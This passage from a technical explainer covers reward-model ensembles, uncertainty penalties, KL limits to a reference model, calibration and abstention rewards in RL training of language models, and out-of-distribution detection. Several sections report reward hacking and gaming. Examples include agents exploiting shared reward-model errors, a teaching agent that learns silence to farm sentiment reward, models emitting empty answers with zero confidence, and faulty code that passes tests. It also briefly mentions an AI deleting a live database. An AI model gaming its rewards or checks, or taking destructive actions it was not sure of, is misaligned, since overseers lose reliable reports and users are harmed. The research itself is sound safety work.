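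A natural defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. If the models make different mistakes, then when one overrates an answer, the others should not. *Helping or Herding* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 25 reward models for each task and model size, made by pretraining five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuning each one five times. On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

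Ensembles of five reward models were less prone to overoptimization than single models, and ensembles whose members were pretrained differently did best. The ensembles still failed when all their members made the same mistake. Language models trained against them wrote summaries that were too short when rewarded for factual consistency and too long when rewarded for quality, and assistants overused formulaic answers. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed which ensembles were vulnerable, because the members performed nearly the same on familiar data.

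### Penalizing uncertainty

Designers can go further and lower the reward for any answer on which the reward models disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several such rules are versions of one formula. If r is the uncertain reward, the language model should maximize

−β × ln E[exp(−r/β)]

Here E[...] is an average over the possible rewards, and β controls how pessimistic the rule is. (This β is unrelated to the one that measured human error in the off-switch game.) The formula gives the plain average of the reward models' scores when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to zero. If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, it gives their average minus their variance divided by 2β.

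Suppose that ten reward models score three answers, with β equal to 1.

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest score | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Five give 0.6, five give 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| Bad, fools eight models | Eight give 2, two give −2 | 1.2 | −2 | −0.08 |
| Bad, fools all ten | Ten give 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average favours the bad answer that eight of the ten reward models overrate. Either pessimistic rule rejects that answer but favours the one that all ten overrate. The penalty protects against mistakes on which the models disagree, but steers the optimizer towards mistakes they share. Hahami and colleagues therefore make calibration a condition of their method, since the variance is useful only if it reflects the reward models' true uncertainty.

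Disagreement can't reveal a shared mistake even in principle. Take any explanation of the scores, then suppose that the answer's true quality is one point lower and that every reward model overrates it by one point more. The scores are exactly the same, so nobody can tell the two cases apart without outside evidence of quality. Afrin and Shihab prove this for ensembles in general. They also give the variance of the average error when J reward models each have error variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ:

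σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If the variance of each model's error (σ²) is 1 and the correlation between any two models' errors (ρ) is 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 0.505. In one test on real reward models, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

Afrin and Shihab then compared ways of combining five reward models to choose among 32 answers to a mathematics problem. The plain average chose a right answer on 10% of 120 test problems, and an uncertainty penalty did so on about 11%, a difference well within chance. None of the other rules clearly beat the average on accuracy either. Using five models instead of one raised accuracy by about three percentage points. The language model that wrote the answers was very small and solved only 3% of the problems, so a stronger one might have given a clearer result.

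In other settings, penalties have worked much better. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduced an agent's reward wherever its value estimates disagreed with each other or simulated human raters disagreed among themselves. This cut incidents of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high proxy reward without doing what the designers wanted, by up to 93.6% across simple grid worlds and simulated robots. The method assumes that a reward is likely to be badly wrong only where the measured uncertainty is high. That may well be true in a small environment whose designer decides where the raters disagree, but it fails wherever the reward is badly wrong and the measured uncertainty is low.

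In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to discard information unrelated to human preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that answers which exploited the reward model were outliers in its internal representation. Penalizing distance from ordinary answers in that representation made training more stable, and they proved that the penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic reward. Because the method doesn't rely on disagreement between models, it can catch an answer that fools a whole ensemble, provided that the answer is unusual in a way the representation preserves.

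These results support using an uncertainty penalty, but not relying on it alone. A penalty removes errors where the estimated uncertainty is high, so the optimizer has fewer to exploit, and a short search may not find any of the rest. But the reduction in errors that researchers measure applies to the amount of optimization they used, and a longer search can undo a tenfold improvement, as the filtered plans showed.

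### Staying close to a trusted model

RLHF usually has another safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, typically the language model before this training. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also measured how far Rob's hypotheses about Alice were from the truth. Direct preference optimization is a simpler method that trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, and it has a single setting that controls how close the model stays to its reference.

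Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this form of conservatism can backfire. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model at three levels of closeness to its reference, then trained each version further against an ensemble of three small reward models. They measured the damage by adding up the periods in which the proxy reward had risen more than accuracy on mathematics problems. The total was 31 for the least conservative version, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the most conservative.

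The evidence for this is weak. The experiment had only three settings and no error bars, and three unrelated results would come out in increasing order one time in six. For most of the training, accuracy held up better than the proxy reward by the paper's own measure. The more conservative versions also had a stronger penalty in the later phase, so the earlier training may not explain the difference. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied and so easier to push toward ones the reward models score wrongly, but they found almost the same variety in all three versions. The result is worth testing in a larger experiment before anyone avoids conservative training because of it.

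In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise a better-founded worry about the reference model that an agent must stay close to. Their reference model is an imitator, which predicts what trusted people would do. It is Bayesian and open-minded, so it never gives an action zero probability just because it hasn't seen anyone take it. This avoids the false certainty of agents that consider too few hypotheses, but the paper shows that an optimizer can exploit it.

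Suppose a trusted engineer would never delete a live database, but the imitator has seen only some of her decisions and gives deletion a probability of 0.1%. An agent that deletes the database 0.1% of the time has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator, although its divergence from the engineer is infinite. An agent that deletes it every time has a divergence from the imitator of ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), which a limit of 10 nats would allow.

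Theorem 1 extends the argument to any objective and any event that has never happened before. Once the event happens, for any target value below the best achievable value of the objective, some policy reaches the target while its total divergence from the imitator stays below a limit. The limit depends on the length of the shortest computer programs that describe the objective, the event, and a number combining the target value with the probability of the history so far. It doesn't depend on how long the agent keeps acting or on how safely the trusted people behaved.

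The proof gives each of the imitator's hypotheses about people a twin. The twin makes the same predictions until the new event happens, then predicts that people will switch to pursuing the agent's objective. Since the event has never happened, the evidence so far fits both hypotheses equally well. The twin is less probable only because its program is longer, which gives it a lower prior. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the twin has about a millionth of the original's probability. If the agent then behaves as the twin predicts, its total divergence from the imitator is about 14 nats, however long it keeps to the new policy.

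The imitator's prior favours simple hypotheses, meaning short programs, and each additional bit halves a hypothesis's probability. "Maximize this total" is a short instruction even if carrying it out takes great ingenuity, whereas a full description of how a careful engineer behaves is very long. Simple behaviour is therefore especially hard for an open-minded imitator to rule out in a new situation, and behaviour that gets nearly the maximum reward may be simple in this sense.

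More training data gives little protection. As more events become familiar, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, so the safe limit on divergence can rise. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite huge datasets.

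The theorem shows only that such a policy exists within the limit. A training process might never find it, and it is dangerous only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, a claim Cohen and colleagues take from earlier work. The imitator in the theorem is also Solomonoff induction, an ideal that no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues reply that if extremely careful and open-minded reasoning fails in this way, people should be wary of systems that come closer to it.

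An experiment tested for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as judged by a small classifier, and a strict limit kept its total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier rated as neutral, giving a reliable reward of 0.5. The agent used up much of its divergence limit at the start to establish the silence. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so the agent hardly had to diverge from it after that. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

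GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared the transcripts and rated unmodified Mixtral's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time, and better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. A 10-nat limit allows the agent to always do something that Mixtral would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's imitation of it.

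The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer amplifies a simple behaviour that the imitator hasn't ruled out. It doesn't show that high-reward policies are generally simple, since silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded here. It also suggests that developers should limit the total divergence over a conversation or task rather than the average per word, because an agent can concentrate its divergence in a few early steps that change everything afterwards. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the agents were silent at least as often, although their average divergence per word was lower.

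Cohen and colleagues see the problem in the imitator rather than in the KL divergence, which at least forbids any action that the reference model gives zero probability. They would replace the imitator with one that gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses assigns, and that asks a person for help when those hypotheses disagree. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large language model.

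## Does reinforcement learning make language models overconfident?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using a program that checks each answer, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem, which avoids the mistakes of a reward model. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Even if the check is always correct, this reward gives a model no incentive to admit doubt.

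### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has probability p of answering a question correctly. Answering scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam that gives no credit for blanks. A model that always guesses will outscore one that knows the same things but admits when it is unsure.

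Most benchmarks use the same scoring, so the incentive also affects which models developers choose to release. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained more often and made far fewer errors.

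The cure is to penalize wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining still earns 0, answering is worth p − L(1 − p) on average. This is positive only if

p > L/(1 + L)

The threshold is 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. This is Chow's rule on a different scale, with L = 9 corresponding to a penalty of 0.1 for declining. The one-in-2,000 threshold in the PocketOS example corresponds to L = 1,999.

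In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues added the scoring rule to each SimpleQA question and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more when the penalty for errors was higher, but at L = 3 and L = 9 all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. The negative scores at L = 9 mean that each model was right on fewer than 90% of the questions it chose to answer. All four models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

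The researchers also tried a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers differ. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the penalty for errors, the safeguard improved every model's score.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found even less response to stated penalties. They gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, and warned that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. Models may have responded more to penalties on SimpleQA because it is probably easier to recognize that one doesn't know an obscure fact than to spot a flaw in one's own reasoning. Some models expressed uncertainty in their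 written reasoning but answered anyway. The AI in the PocketOS accident may likewise have had doubts that didn't change what it did.

### What happens to confidence during training

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word of existing text, which rewards accurate probabilities. If a sentence continues with one word 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, the best prediction is 70% and 30%. RLVR rewards something else. Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 70% chance of being right and answer B a 30% chance. If the model gives answer A with probability a, its expected reward is

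0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a

This is highest when a is 1, so training pushes the model to answer A every time. A is still right only 70% of the time, but anyone who treats the model's output probability as its confidence will conclude that the model is 100% confident.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove that a policy that puts all its probability on a single written solution is among the best unless training also rewards variety. They state a stronger result, that the best policy must do this, but if a problem has two correct solutions, any mixture of them earns the full reward.

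Concentrating on one answer can also hide alternatives that a user needs. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) give the example of a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who may have appendicitis or a kidney stone. They trained a model to list several diagnoses, which raised its score for covering the correct ones from 0.62 to 0.79. But its first diagnosis was right 42% of the time instead of 50%.

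When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, its average confidence, judged by output probability, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. To see whether this rise was justified, they used the expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting answers into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. For the overconfident agent with 300 claims in the first section's table, the gaps are 3, 12 and 14 percentage points, so the error is about 0.097.

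They also reported a positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, it rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This suggests that overconfidence got worse, but the other measures are mixed:

| Measure for Qwen3-8B | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Calibration error, output probability | 0.311 | 0.248 |
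| Positive calibration error, output probability | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| Positive calibration error, stated confidence | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| Ranking score, output probability | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| Ranking score, stated confidence | 0.609 | 0.532 |

The ordinary calibration error fell, partly because the model got more answers right. The positive error also fell when the model stated its confidence as a number. The reported positive error is larger than the ordinary one, which is impossible under the published formula, so Ma and colleagues may have averaged over only the overconfident bins. The ranking score is the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. This score fell for both kinds of confidence, which matters more for abstention than the calibration error does.

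In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared models' calibration on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. They trained the models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, after removing some of the necessary passages so that many questions were hard to answer. They tested the models on HotpotQA and on six other question sets in areas such as trivia, mathematics and science. The table gives the calibration error of the models' stated confidence.

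| Model | HotpotQA, before RLVR | HotpotQA, after RLVR | Unfamiliar tasks, before RLVR | Unfamiliar tasks, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

All three models were poorly calibrated before this training. On HotpotQA, calibration error fell sharply in the two models whose accuracy rose most. On unfamiliar tasks, RLVR made calibration clearly worse in one model and hardly changed it in the others. These results better support the claim that RLVR leaves models overconfident than the claim that it makes them overconfident. Training may still make models less willing to abstain. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, as evidence that training models to reason often makes them worse at recognizing when they should not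 answer.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between q and the outcome. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

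p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then p², which increases with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With a 70% chance of being right, a model that states its true chance gets 0.49 on average, and one that claims certainty gets 0.40. With a 30% chance, the averages are 0.09 and −0.40.

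The RLCR reward is closely related to the penalty for wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, consider a model that faces every abstention threshold t at once, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model that states confidence q answers wherever t is below q and abstains elsewhere. If each threshold has a weight of 2(1 − t), the total reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. An RLCR model therefore doesn't need to know the stakes during training, because an operator can set the threshold later.

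On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.03 after training with RLCR and 0.37 after RLVR, with almost the same accuracy (62.1% and 63.0%). On unfamiliar tasks, both errors were higher, at 0.21 for RLCR and 0.46 for RLVR. RLCR also improved the calibration of the other two models on both kinds of task, though Qwen3-8B still had an error of 0.23 on HotpotQA.

Designers have to balance the two parts of the reward. If they reward calibration alone, an honest model earns −p(1 − p), which is as high when its answer is certainly wrong as when it is certainly right. Damani and colleagues tried this on a model that had already learned to answer well. It switched to empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it a perfect Brier score and an accuracy of 0%.

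Giving calibration too much weight can cause a partial version of the same failure. If the Brier penalty is doubled, a model that reports its confidence accurately has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p, its chance of being right, is below 50%. On hard questions it gets a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters this way and compared it with one trained on correctness alone. On a version of HotpotQA with missing passages, accuracy was 53% instead of 63% on easy questions and 10% instead of 21% on hard ones. Accuracy hardly changed on one set of mathematics problems but fell to almost zero on another. The calibration score is itself a proxy reward, and training can raise it without making the model more useful.

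Even with the right weights, training for accuracy and training for calibration can interfere with each other. Ma and colleagues prove that if a model is overconfident and its confidence tends to be higher when it is right, changes that raise accuracy conflict with changes that improve calibration. In their mathematics tests, RLCR reached 56.5% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for RLVR. They avoided this loss by using one reward for the words of the answer and another for the words that state the confidence, which gave 60.8% accuracy and a slightly lower calibration error than RLCR. Damani and colleagues saw almost no loss of accuracy with RLCR, so the conflict doesn't always reduce accuracy much in practice.

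A designer may also want a model to err towards caution. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that penalize overstated confidence more than understated confidence, but still give the most reward, on average, for reporting confidence honestly. The resulting models were generally less overconfident than those trained with rewards that penalize understated confidence more. Rewards that favor caution could suit an agent with access to a live database, since in the off-switch example excess doubt did about a tenth as much damage as excess confidence.

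### Rewarding abstention

A more direct approach, which Mohamadi and colleagues call Reinforced Hesitation, builds the penalty for wrong answers into training. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses a fixed number of points. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems, using a different penalty for each copy. The table gives results per 100 questions, with total scores calculated for two penalties that might apply when the model is used.

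| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error loses 1 | Score if an error loses 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | About 0 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.25 | About 6 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.75 | 34.4 | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and only about one right answer in 90. The larger penalty removed more errors, but the model also left unanswered many problems it could have solved. This tradeoff is worthwhile if errors are very harmful, but not if they are easy to correct.

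The models also learned to abstain selectively. On logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. Its error rate fell from 15% to below 2%. With a penalty of 10, the model at one point abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles but later answered most of them again. With a penalty of 20, it learned to abstain on every puzzle.

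An agent's stakes can change from one action to the next, so a single model that adjusts to them would be useful. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on a range of penalties and told it which one applied each time. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and did not match the models trained for a particular penalty. Those specialized models also scored better than an RLCR-style model with a confidence threshold whenever errors were penalized. For now, developers may have to choose between a model that suits one level of risk and a more flexible one that abstains less well.

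*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of reward, with a penalty of 1, to train Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions using retrieved documents. On the CRAG benchmark, the model's share of wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Training that treated abstention as an error raised accuracy further, to 60.3%, but the model almost never abstained and 39.5% of its answers were wrong. Compared with that training, distinguishing abstention from error cut wrong answers by about half and lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points.

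A similar reward failed badly on harder questions. *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave a model 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount r for saying it was uncertain. When r was 0.5 or more, Llama-3.1-8B learned to claim uncertainty on every mathematics problem in training. Qwen3-8B, which is much better at mathematics, almost never claimed uncertainty.

The training algorithm helps explain this. It has the model write several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. "Uncertain" scores above average exactly when the share of right answers among the other responses is below r. With r at 0.5, training therefore encourages "Uncertain" on questions the model usually gets wrong and discourages it on questions it usually gets right.

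The Llama model's abstentions were partly a sensible response to the reward. It solved only about 19% of the benchmark problems before training, so with r at 0.5 it should have abstained on most of them. But it had solved 46% of the problems in one benchmark, and some of those were presumably worth attempting. Claiming uncertainty every time also stops the model from improving. If all its responses to a question say "uncertain", they all get the same reward, and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. The model also no longer finds the occasional correct solution it could have learned from.

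The reward in *TruthRL* is equivalent to Zeng and colleagues' reward with r at 0.5. Adding 1 to each of its values and halving the result gives 1, 0.5 and 0, and such changes don't affect the algorithm. With equivalent rewards, the same Llama model learned useful caution on factual questions, where it was right about half the time before training, but learned to avoid answering mathematics questions entirely, where it was usually wrong. A fixed reward for expressing doubt has to suit both the stakes and the model's current ability, which changes during training.

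Zeng and colleagues' method, UCPO, adjusts the reward instead. It compares right and wrong answers only with each other, and it rewards "uncertain" more when errors are common and less as the model improves. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B responded "uncertain" to about 39% of the mathematics test problems. Of the answers it did give, 28% were right on average, up from 19% before training. UCPO avoids the collapse, but the model was still wrong on most of the questions it answered, so it abstains far too rarely for high-stakes use.

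### Is stated confidence an internal estimate?

A model that is right 62% of the time could give 62% as its confidence in every answer and be perfectly calibrated, like the forecaster who called every deletion 80% safe. Its Brier score would be 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model scored 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the RLVR model. A model could therefore get most of this improvement by learning one suitable number and repeating it.

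Damani and colleagues found that this kind of habit made a model look much better calibrated than it was. Their RLVR model nearly always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%. This matched its accuracy of about 90% on a set of common-sense questions, but it expressed much the same confidence on far harder questions.

The RLCR model used a wide range of confidence levels. Its ranking score on HotpotQA was 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the RLVR model, though it still gave a right answer lower confidence than a wrong one in nearly a third of comparisons. When Damani and colleagues had it reassess the same solution several times, its confidence varied fairly little. It varied more when the model solved the question again from the start, which suggests that its confidence depends partly on the particular solution.

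Much of the RLCR model's good calibration seems to come from training on confidence rather than from writing about doubt. Asking the RLVR model to discuss its uncertainties first reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped that discussion, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the RLVR model's.

RLVR may leave a model with information about its own errors that it doesn't express. Damani and colleagues trained a separate model to judge the RLVR model's HotpotQA answers from its written reasoning, and this judge reached a ranking score of 0.66. But the judge was a capable language model and could have noticed mistakes the RLVR model had missed. A simpler test used a linear probe, a small formula that estimates confidence from a model's internal activity. The probe's ranking score was only 0.55 on HotpotQA, but on mathematics it was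 0.65, compared with 0.47 for the model's stated confidence. The mathematics result is some evidence that the model has an internal signal that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. The result doesn't show that RLCR teaches a model to report that signal, since the probe was applied only to the RLVR model.

RLCR works less well on questions unlike those used in training. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers added up to about 100%, but on unfamiliar questions the total often exceeded 100%. This could mean that RLCR mainly teaches a manner of speaking that suits the training questions. But we would expect the same result if the model had a real internal estimate that became less accurate on unfamiliar material.

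Even a perfect internal estimate would only give the probability that the answer will pass the check. Tan and colleagues warn that errors in checking can carry over into a model's confidence. Suppose a coding model learns that a certain kind of faulty program always passes the tests. RLCR then gives the highest reward for writing such a program and stating 100% confidence in it.

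## Can a model recognize inputs unlike its training data?

The RLCR model's stated confidence became less accurate on questions unlike those in its training. This would matter less if the model could recognize unfamiliar questions, because it could then abstain or ask someone. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods are designed to recognize inputs from outside the training distribution. Most of them compute a score for each input and flag the input when the score crosses a threshold, but the scores measure different things.

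| Basis of the score | What it measures | An unfamiliar input it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How strongly the model prefers one of its known answers | A dog that a car-or-truck classifier confidently labels a truck |
| Distance between features | How far the input is from the training examples in the model's internal encoding | A dog that the model encodes in the same way as a cat |
| Ensemble | How much several separately trained models disagree | An input that all the models get wrong in the same way |
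| Density model | How probable the input is under a model of the training data | A texture that the model reconstructs as easily as its training photographs |

A classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 100%. The simplest detector flags an input when the highest of these probabilities is low. Distance methods use the layer before the logits, where the network represents the input as a long list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, measures how far these features are from the average for each class, relative to how much the training examples vary in each direction. A difference of 2 counts as 4 in a direction where the examples typically vary by 0.5, but as 1 where they vary by 2.

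Like the reward models in an ensemble, separately trained classifiers often agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Training many models takes a lot of compute, so Rabanser compared snapshots from a single training run and used their disagreement to decide when the classifier should abstain. A density model learns which inputs are common in the training data, without regard to their classes.

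### Calibration worsens as shift grows

An input can be unfamiliar in two ways. Under covariate shift, it looks different from the training data but still belongs to a known class, like a photograph of a cat in fog. Under semantic shift, it belongs to a class the model has never seen, so every answer the model can give is wrong.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large comparison of uncertainty estimates under both kinds of shift. They used test photographs from CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger images in 1,000 classes. They distorted the photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. This gave 80 distorted versions of each test set, and they measured the expected calibration error on every version.

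| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, which developers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar data. It worked well on that data and under mild distortion, but calibration error rose sharply as the distortion grew. When Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the data in a set of online advertisements with random values, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median error from 0.097 to 0.113. Ensembles did best on photographs, and five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. But on the advertisements, the ensembles'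 calibration error was about the same as a single network's.

Inputs from unknown classes caused more serious trouble. Networks trained on handwritten digits mostly gave confident answers for images of letters. In another test, networks trained to identify ten kinds of bacteria from their DNA received a mixture that included 60 other kinds. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right, when at least 90% should have been. The 65% figure depends on the proportion of unknown bacteria in the mixture.

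### Why confidence can rise far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common type of network becomes more certain as inputs move away from its training data. Its units apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits change at a constant rate.

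Anyone who moves outward in a straight line must eventually enter a last region and stay there, because the number of regions is finite and a straight line can't return to one it has left. From then on, each logit rises or falls steadily. Unless the top two happen to change at exactly the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit. With two classes, the confidence is

1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

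Suppose the gap grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. The table also shows the effect of temperature scaling with a divisor of 2, which halves the gap.

| Distance | Gap | Confidence | Confidence after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 92% | 78% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% | 92% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% |

At distance 40, the scaled network also reaches 99.995% confidence. Temperature scaling and abstaining below a confidence threshold therefore only postpone the problem. The network's confidence reflects how far an input is from the boundary between the two classes, and an input can be very far from that boundary without resembling anything in either class.

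A radial basis function network avoids this effect because it computes its outputs from the input's similarity to stored training examples. When an input is far from every stored example, the similarities approach zero and the network gives each class about the same probability. Hein and colleagues also proved this, and said that finding an ordinary neural network with the same property was an important open problem.

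Their theorem about ReLU networks requires inputs that can grow without bound, but an image's pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness. To see whether the effect still mattered, they took images of random noise and multiplied every pixel by the same number until the network was 99.9% confident. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, the typical multiplier was only 8.1. After they cut the pixels back to the permitted range, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident in at least 98.7% of these images. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, the networks behind today's language models, because they also use other operations.

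### Uncertain and unfamiliar are different things

Better detectors followed, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that the whole approach has a basic flaw. Training rewards a classifier only for telling its own classes apart, so it need not learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

Li and colleagues first tested whether a network's confidence could be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. They trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks, then showed it dogs. It labelled many of the dogs trucks, with the same range of confidence it had for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two groups. The opposite error, treating familiar inputs as unfamiliar, is also common. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network trained on ImageNet is rightly unsure which label to give. Li and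 colleagues also tested how well detectors separated these photographs from truly unfamiliar ones. The probability that a detector rated an unfamiliar photograph as more suspicious than a familiar one was only about 0.6.

They also tested 14 image models on three collections of unfamiliar images. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, and the detectors accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones. If an agent with such a detector meets 1,000 inputs, ten of them unfamiliar, it will raise about 50 false alarms, correctly flag about three of the unfamiliar inputs and miss the other seven. The largest model, which had trained on internet-scale data, did better but still accepted between 45% and 56% of unfamiliar images, depending on the collection. Using the largest logit instead of the highest probability lowered that model's acceptance rate to 34% on a collection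 of textures.

Distances between features can also fail to identify unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. Training didn't require it to distinguish cats from dogs, so it encoded both in almost the same way. When the researchers used the Mahalanobis distance to tell dogs from the three familiar classes, the ranking score was only 0.537.

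Even when the features contain the necessary information, the detector has to pick it out. Li and colleagues found that using only the most relevant directions in feature space improved the ranking score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they could identify those directions only by looking at the unfamiliar images in advance, and the best directions for one collection of images made detection worse on others.

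Density models seem more promising because they estimate directly how common an input is among familiar inputs, but a detector must compare that with how common it is among unfamiliar ones, which a density model doesn't estimate. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers that follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density model gives 2 and −2 the same score because they are equally improbable as familiar inputs. But 2 is about seven times as probable among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones, while −2 is about 400 times as probable among familiar inputs as among unfamiliar ones.

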